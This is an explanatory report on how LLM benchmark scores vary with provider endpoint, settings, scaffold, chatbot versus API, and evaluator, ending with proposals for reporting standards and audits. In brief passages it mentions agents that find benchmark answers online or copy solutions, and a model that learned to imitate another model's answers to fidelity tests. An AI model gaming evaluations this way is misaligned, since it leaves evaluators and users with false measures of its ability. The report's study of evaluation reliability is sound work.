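Ventor-QTest, from a research lab at the Chinese company Tencent, measures how far an endpoint is from a reference rather than identifying the model. Its first measure, average fidelity loss, uses 12 prompts that ask the model to choose a digit at random. The evaluator sends each prompt 50 times and compares the frequency of each digit with its probability in the reference. If *p* is the reference's probability for a digit and *q* is the endpoint's, the distance is the sum of *q* ln(*q*/*p*) over the digits. If the reference is split 50:50 between two digits and the endpoint is split 80:20, the distance is 0.8 ln 1.6 + 0.2 ln 0.4 ≈ 0.19. The published measure also corrects for chance variation from having only 50 answers per prompt.

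The second measure, extreme fidelity loss, is for endpoints that are usually fine but occasionally go wrong. The endpoint generates 20 texts of 500 tokens each, and the reference calculates the probability of each token. The measure is based on the texts that deviate most, because an average would hide them. The first measure costs about a third of a cent per endpoint at DeepSeek's August prices, but the second needs 10,000 requests to the reference.

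Wu and colleagues tested DeepSeek V4 Flash on the official API, which served as the reference, and on six third-party endpoints. The official API's average fidelity loss was about zero, as expected. The other six ranged from 0.12 to 0.57, and all differed significantly from the reference. But all seven scored between 69.7% and 74.7% on GPQA-Diamond, and neither fidelity loss nor the typical deviation in long texts had much association with those scores. If anything, endpoints with more deviation in long texts scored slightly higher.

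This could mean that the deviations do not matter for such questions, but the experiment is too small to show it. Each endpoint answered the 198 questions once. If half the variance in a single run's score comes from run-to-run variation, as assumed earlier, the scores from seven runs of one unchanged endpoint would typically span about 6 points. The observed scores spanned 5, so there may have been no real differences in accuracy for the measures to predict. With seven endpoints, a correlation would also have to be above about 0.75 to be statistically significant.

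The result shows that an endpoint can fail a sensitive statistical test without a large drop in its benchmark score. So a failed test is a good reason to run the benchmark on a reference too, but not a reason to assume the endpoint's score is too low.

Wu and colleagues suggest that extreme deviations may matter more in long agent tasks. The DigitalOcean endpoint, which had the largest deviations, solved 37.1% of the tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.1, compared with 53.9% for the official API. Its success rate fell from 82.6% on the shortest quarter of the tasks to 13.6% on the longest. However, 47 of its 56 failures were timeouts, so the endpoint may simply have been slow. Long tasks are also harder for every endpoint, and the average success rate on five others fell from 76.5% to 28.2%.

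### Later changes and recognised tests

These checks describe an endpoint only at the time of the test, because a provider can install a new inference engine or lower its output cap the next day. Providers also add and remove endpoints. By late November, Artificial Analysis' *GLM-5.3 (Max) API Provider Benchmarking & Analysis* listed 28 endpoints for GLM-5.3, two more than a few weeks earlier, with prices that differed by a factor of 21.

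When a benchmark takes several days, the evaluator can send the same small set of test questions at the start and end of the run. If the answers or their lengths change noticeably, the endpoint probably changed in between. A published index result is useful for choosing an endpoint, but it doesn't replace this check.

A provider could also recognise test questions and send them to a properly configured copy of the model while giving other customers a cheaper one. This is easy when the questions are public, as are half of Moonshot AI's tool-call requests and all of Parikh's questions. Secret questions help, but Wu and colleagues point out that a provider could still recognise the type of question, since few customers ask for a random digit 50 times. They also cite research in which a model learned to imitate another model's answers to such tests.

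DiFR has an advantage here because it can use any ordinary request as a test if the endpoint accepts seeds. An evaluator could run the whole benchmark with known seeds, save the answers and later check a random sample against a trusted copy of the model. The provider would not know which answers the evaluator would check. This would show whether the published score came from the advertised model, but not whether other customers get the same service, because a provider might recognise the benchmark.

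## Reporting a score and comparing published scores

How someone should run a benchmark depends on whether they want to rank models, find out the most a model can do, or buy access to one.

| Purpose | Scaffold | Provider and reasoning effort | Failed requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ranking models | One standard scaffold for all | A provider that matches a reference; the developer's recommended settings | Rerun |
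| Finding the most a model can do | The best available | The most reliable provider; the highest effort | Rerun |
| Choosing a service | The one the buyer will use | The endpoint and effort the buyer will pay for | Count as failures |

Epoch AI normally reruns failed requests and counted them as failures only in its provider test.

A score measured for one purpose can mislead when used for another. For example, a company that needs to reply to customers within ten seconds learns little from a score the model achieved by reasoning for ten minutes per question.

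### The highest score across settings

Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index* combines many benchmarks into a single scale for comparing models over time. For each model and benchmark, Epoch AI takes the highest score across settings such as reasoning effort and provider. Aigazine's *Epoch AI updates capability index with stronger benchmarking method* reports that the index previously scored each configuration separately. Epoch AI pools results only if the models have the same name and release date, so each version of GPT-4o keeps its own score.

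The index covers 264 models and 59 benchmarks. Epoch AI runs 13 of the benchmarks itself, takes scores for 32 from outside leaderboards, and uses developers' own figures for the other 14, which are mostly older tests such as MMLU and GSM8K. The index leaves out models with fewer than four scores.

Before combining the scores, Epoch AI adjusts for guessing and for faulty questions. If *s* is the raw score, *g* the score from blind guessing and *m* the highest score the faulty questions allow, the adjustment amounts to:

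adjusted score = (*s* − *g*) / (*m* − *g*)

On GPQA-Diamond, *g* is 25%, so a raw score of 80% becomes 55/75, or 73%. The first version of FrontierMath had errors in 43% of its Tier 1–3 problems, which makes *m* 57%. Gemini 3 Pro's 38% on those problems would become 67%.

The highest-score rule keeps other people's mistakes from lowering a model's reported score. For GLM-4.6, it would keep the score of about 80% from the best providers and ignore the endpoints that scored below 40%. It also gives readers one number per model instead of five or six for different effort levels.

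But that number doesn't show which settings produced it or what they cost. A model's best result on one benchmark may come from high effort and its best result on another from medium effort, so the index can combine results that no customer gets from a single configuration.

Reporting the highest of several scores also overstates the result slightly by chance. Suppose four settings are equally good, and an evaluator runs GPQA-Diamond once with each. With a true score of 77% and the even split of variance assumed earlier, the highest score will be about 2 points too high on average. With 16 runs per setting, the excess falls to about half a point. This raises the reported scores of models tested in many configurations more than those of models with a single result.

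A more serious problem is that the rule can select inflated scores. If an agent found the answers online in one run and had to work them out in another, the first run counts. The rule's reliability therefore depends on the benchmarks, and some have known faults. SWE-bench Verified is still among the 59 benchmarks, although Epoch AI labels it "Flawed", and the index uses Terminal-Bench 2.0 rather than the repaired version 2.1.

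### Developers' scores and independent runs

If settings can change a score this much, developers could choose settings that raise their models' scores. Epoch AI looked for signs of this on GPQA-Diamond. It took the best-performing model it had tested from each of eight developers and compared its own score with the published one.

| Model | Published score | Epoch AI's score | Difference | Epoch AI's standard error |
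|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 85.7% | 84.5% | +1.2 | 2.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 74.9% | 73.2% | +1.7 | 3.2 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 71.5% | 71.7% | −0.2 | 3.2 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 69.8% | 67.0% | +2.8 | 2.8 |
| Grok 4 | 87.5% | 87.0% | +0.5 | 2.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 86.4% | 84.8% | +1.6 | 2.6 |
| Qwen 3 | 71.1% | 70.7% | +0.4 | 2.7 |
| Mistral Large 2407 | 48.6% | 51.3% | −2.7 | 2.7 |

Epoch AI divided each difference by its standard error. None of the results came near the 1.96 needed for significance, and Epoch AI concluded that systematic overstatement is rare.

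The test is more lenient than it looks, because a developer could add 5 points to a score with a standard error of 2.7 points and still pass. Much of that standard error comes from the choice of questions, which can't explain a difference between the two scores because both sides used the same 198 questions.

Averaging across models gives a more precise comparison. Mistral's score came from an outside evaluator that the company endorsed, so it isn't really self-reported. The developers' scores for the other seven models average 1.1 points higher than Epoch AI's. If every developer ran the benchmark once, this average would have a standard error of about 0.8 points, and the difference could easily be chance. Chance would be a less likely explanation if each developer averaged several runs. Even then, settings better suited to the models could explain a difference of about a point, without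 any intent to mislead.

So the evidence rules out large exaggeration for these models on this benchmark. It doesn't cover agent benchmarks, where developers have many more choices. The test also included only one model per developer, which left out Claude 3.5 Sonnet. That model's 10-point mismatch, described earlier, is more than three standard errors and would have failed the test. Still, anyone who finds two scores for the same model should look for a difference in setup before suspecting the developer.

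*Toward a better evaluations ecosystem*, a post whose author also wrote OpenAI's critique of SWE-bench Verified, lists many such differences in how developers have run that benchmark. Anthropic gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet a planning tool, then removed the tool and turned reasoning off for Claude 4. It turned reasoning back on for Opus 4.6 and averaged 25 runs, then reduced that to 5 for Opus 4.7. OpenAI kept to its subset of 477 tasks, while Google apparently ran all 500 for Gemini 3 and averaged 10 runs.

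The post says that almost none of the scores in one of Anthropic's comparison tables are comparable, which is an overstatement. Averaging 25 runs instead of 5 makes a score more precise but doesn't systematically raise or lower it, and the missing tasks probably change little. Turning reasoning on, however, can raise a score substantially.

Majority voting, where the evaluator asks the same question many times and grades only the most common answer, can also change a score. A model that answers a question correctly 60% of the time and scatters its wrong answers would almost always get it right in a vote of 64. According to the post, OpenAI used votes of 64 for o1 on the mathematics contest AIME and votes of 8 for o3. For GPT-5 it seems to have dropped voting and given the model tools instead. The three models' scores therefore measured different things, even though the benchmark name was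 the same.

### From the API to the chatbot

Nearly all of these scores come from APIs, but most people use models through a chatbot. Wang and colleagues, whose tests of API settings are described above, mainly wanted to know whether API scores hold in ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. Between March and May 2026, they tested seven systems on six benchmarks of general abilities and three others covering social bias, sycophancy and factual knowledge.

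They sent every question five times to the chatbot's website and five times to the closest matching API model, within seconds of each other. Each attempt on the website used a fresh browser profile and a new chat, with memory and personalisation off. They also turned off web search and other tools, except in Gemini, which doesn't allow this, so they asked the model not to search. The same program graded both sets of answers. A manual check of 1,280 items agreed with the program's reading of the answers in 98.7% of cases, so grading errors are unlikely to explain much of any difference between the two sets.

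API scores were 3.4 points higher than chatbot scores on average. The gap ranged from 1.9 points for Gemini 3 Flash Thinking to 4.6 for GPT 5.4 Thinking. Chatbots were also less consistent. Two API runs agreed 96.9% of the time on whether the model got a question right, compared with 94.8% for two chatbot runs.

Single benchmarks moved much more. Claude Haiku 4.5 did 28.4 points better through the API on the sycophancy test, and GPT 5.4 Thinking did 19.0 points better on WinoGrande, which tests common sense by asking what a word in a sentence refers to. Some gaps went the other way, and some reversed the order of two models:

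| Benchmark | Model | API | Chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|
| WinoGrande | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 92.4% | 88.3% |
| WinoGrande | Claude Haiku 4.5 | 87.3% | 89.0% |
| BBQ (social bias) | GPT 5.4 Thinking | 92.8% | 90.8% |
| BBQ (social bias) | GPT 5.3 Instant | 91.5% | 93.9% |

The rank correlation between API and chatbot scores averaged 0.52, where 1 means the same order. It was 0.96 on the knowledge test, where scores ran from about 12% to 63%, and 0.11 on MMLU, where all seven systems scored between about 92% and 96%. Systems with similar scores easily swap ranks, so the low average is due more to benchmarks where scores are close than to chatbots changing the order of strong and weak models.

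The cause of the accuracy gap remains unknown. Hidden system messages were the most obvious possible cause. In the test described earlier, Wang and colleagues added the publicly circulated versions to API requests. This made the API about as inconsistent as the chatbots, but the average size of the accuracy gap fell only from 6.5 to 6.4 points. (These averages are larger than 3.4 because they ignore the direction of each gap and cover only five of the systems.) The circulated messages may be incomplete or out of date. Changing the temperature or the amount of reasoning did not explain the gap.

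Outsiders cannot check other possible causes. A company may send some chats to a different version of the model, or alter the answer after the model writes it. The API and the chatbot may also never have run quite the same model.

The gap may be a different size on other questions. For the six general benchmarks, the study used 858 questions from Metabench, which were selected to be especially good at distinguishing between models. Current models answer most questions in the full benchmarks correctly, so the gaps there would probably be smaller. The study also ran each company's systems on only one type of subscription.

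A firm can use API scores if it builds its own software on the API. If it wants chatbot accounts for its staff, it should test the chatbot on a sample of its own work and repeat each question a few times.

### What a score report should state

Readers can only spot differences like these if the evaluator writes the settings down. This is the minimum, with the mistake that each item helps to prevent:

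| What to state | Mistake it helps to prevent |
|---|---|
| Benchmark version and the tasks used | Comparing results from different sets of tasks |
| Full prompt and system message | Blaming the model for an unclear answer format or extra instructions |
| Temperature, other sampling settings and reasoning effort | Treating two settings of one model as two levels of ability |
| Scaffold, its version and the number of attempts per task | Crediting the model with the scaffold's work |
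| Limits on time, memory, tokens and internet access | Counting unfinished work as inability, or a copied solution as skill |
| Exact model name, provider, API format and dates | Missing a faulty endpoint or one that changed during the run |
| Output cap | Counting cut-off answers as wrong reasoning |
| Number of failed requests and how they counted | Reading an outage as a weak model |
| Grading method, including any grading model and its instructions | Comparing a strict grader with a lenient one |
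| Number of runs, the interval and what it covers | Taking chance for progress |

All of this fits on one page, with the results for each question in a separate file.

Epoch AI covers most of the list for the benchmarks it runs. It publishes its task code, its policy on prompts and temperature, the number of runs and a standard error, and readers can usually open the log of every answer. They cannot always see exactly which version of the code produced a score, though Epoch AI says it plans to provide this. Some of the documentation seems out of date. The FAQ lists SimpleQA as a possible later addition, while the index already counts SimpleQA Verified among Epoch AI's own evaluations. The FAQ also lists Chat Completions as the API for OpenAI's models. The choice of API makes no difference on GPQA-Diamond but would matter in an agent test, so a date on every setting would help.

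Artificial Analysis gives more detail about agents. For Terminal-Bench 4.0, it specifies all 66 tasks, three runs, the mini-SWE-agent scaffold, a limit of 500 steps and no shortening of the conversation. It also names its grading models and their reasoning effort. Outsiders can check less of its work, because several parts of its main index use private tasks. With three runs of 66 tasks, a score of 50% would have a standard error of about 5 points, if half the variance of a single run comes from the choice of tasks.

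Artificial Analysis gives zero to attempts that fail with an error on at least two of its benchmarks, while Epoch AI normally reruns them. An unreliable API could therefore lower a model's score from Artificial Analysis without changing its score from Epoch AI.

Artificial Analysis also explains when its scores should not be compared with someone else's. For example, it runs GDP.pdf, a test of answering questions about long documents, created by the company Surge AI. Both companies use the same tasks, but Surge AI sends the raw PDF to the provider, while Artificial Analysis extracts the text and adds images of the pages. They also use different grading models. Artificial Analysis lists these differences in a table and says the scores are not directly comparable.

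Even small updates need this kind of notice. Version 1.1 of the Artificial Analysis endpoint index corrected the answers to two questions on its long-document test, changed the grading model and added runs. Scores for the 45 endpoints with results in both versions changed by 1.6 points on average.

A shared format would make such records easier to compare. *Every Eval Ever* (Batzner, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026) gives an old example: LLaMA 65B was reported to score both 63.7 and 48.8 on MMLU because the tests were run with different evaluation software. The paper's format records who ran the test and whether they developed the model, how they accessed it, the generation settings and how to read the score. It can also hold every answer. Converters fill in the record automatically from three common evaluation programs, including Inspect AI, which Epoch AI uses.

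By May 2026 the public collection held more than 200,000 results from 31 different reporting formats. Batzner and colleagues accept incomplete records, since a strict rule would shut out most existing scores. If a setting is unknown, the record lists it as missing instead of giving a default value. Because of these gaps, two records in the same format can still be impossible to compare.

### Two scores for Claude Opus 4.6

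The two SWE-Bench Pro scores for Claude Opus 4.6 mentioned earlier are a good test case for the list. Anthropic reported 53.4% with its own setup, and the Center for AI Safety reported 56.7% with the plain Terminus-2 scaffold.

The known differences are who ran the test and which scaffold they used. Reasoning effort, time limits and token limits may have differed too. Copied solutions probably explain little of the gap, because Opus 4.6 lost less than 1 point when Cursor sealed this benchmark's test environment.

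The number of runs determines whether chance can explain the 3.3-point gap. If each figure comes from one run of the same 731 tasks, the standard error of the difference is about 1.8 points under the usual even split. Two equally good setups would then differ by 3.3 points or more about 7% of the time. If each figure is an average of five runs, the standard error falls to 0.8 points, and chance is an unlikely explanation.

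Even a real difference would not prove that Terminus-2 suits Opus 4.6 better, since something besides the scaffold may also have changed. To find out, one organisation would have to run both scaffolds with the same limits. The two scores do support the conclusion that Opus 4.6 solves a little over half of these tasks with either setup.

Mixing the sources makes matters worse. OpenAI reported 57.7% for GPT-5.4 and the Center measured 50.5%, so there are four ways to compare the two models:

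| Source for Opus 4.6 | Source for GPT-5.4 | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | OpenAI | GPT-5.4 ahead by 4.3 points |
| Center for AI Safety | OpenAI | GPT-5.4 ahead by 1.0 point |
| Anthropic | Center for AI Safety | Opus 4.6 ahead by 2.9 points |
| Center for AI Safety | Center for AI Safety | Opus 4.6 ahead by 6.2 points |

The last row is the best guide to which model does better with Terminus-2, because it is the only row where the scaffold and evaluator are the same across models. In the other rows, the setups also differ, so differences in scores may not come from the models alone.

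### Independent audits

*Toward a better evaluations ecosystem* proposes that outside auditors, rather than developers, run the benchmarks on new models. The developer would choose the benchmarks and give an auditor API access to the model at least a week before release. The auditor would run the benchmarks with a standard method and publish the results on release day. If the developer wanted to use its own scaffold or tools, the auditor would run the benchmarks with both the standard setup and the developer's, and report both scores.

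The double run is the best part of the plan, because one organisation would control everything except the scaffold. It would have settled the question above for Opus 4.6. ARC Prize already works much like this with its two harnesses. Running GPT-6 Astra once with each at maximum effort costs about $43,000 in total.

The auditor also has to check that the submitted model matches the released one, which the post calls "a nontrivial problem". Developers keep changing their services after release, and an audit of the developer's API would not cover the dozens of other companies that may serve an open-weight model.

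The auditor's funding could threaten its independence. The post suggests using non-profit auditors that have several funders, none of them essential, and no AI companies on their boards. Epoch AI was criticized over OpenAI's funding of FrontierMath, which shows that such ties can quickly damage trust even when the results are sound.

Because the proposal lets the developer choose the benchmarks, a company could test its model privately first and leave out any benchmark on which it did badly. The auditor's promise to publish would only stop the company from hiding a bad result afterwards. A fixed core set for everyone would prevent companies from leaving out those benchmarks.

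Developers also have little reason to join while vague comparisons help them all. According to the post, the first company to take part might make the others look evasive. It gives the example of Euro NCAP, the European crash-test programme that began in 1997. Carmakers first complained that no car could earn the top rating, but a Volvo earned it five months later. Large customers could apply more direct pressure by requiring an audit before they sign a contract. The post recommends that, until auditors exist, developers agree on shared methods for public benchmarks, which would cost much less and could start sooner.

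Checking a benchmark's quality doesn't verify the scores reported on it. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, announced Epoch AI's Benchmark Reviews in October as a consistent source of information on benchmark quality. A review can label a benchmark as verified or flawed, or find too little information to decide. This helps readers avoid tests with wrong answers or broken tasks, but an evaluator could still run a verified benchmark through an endpoint that cuts off half the answers.

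Ganhotra (2026), in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*, wants leaderboard operators to publish such checks themselves, under the rule "no leaderboard without an audit trail". The trail would include the results of any audit, the hidden requirements in the tests, and checks for leaked solutions. If someone has identified a cleaner subset of the tasks, the leaderboard would show a second score on that subset. For SWE-bench Verified, this second score would let readers see how much of a model's lead comes from tasks with faulty tests.
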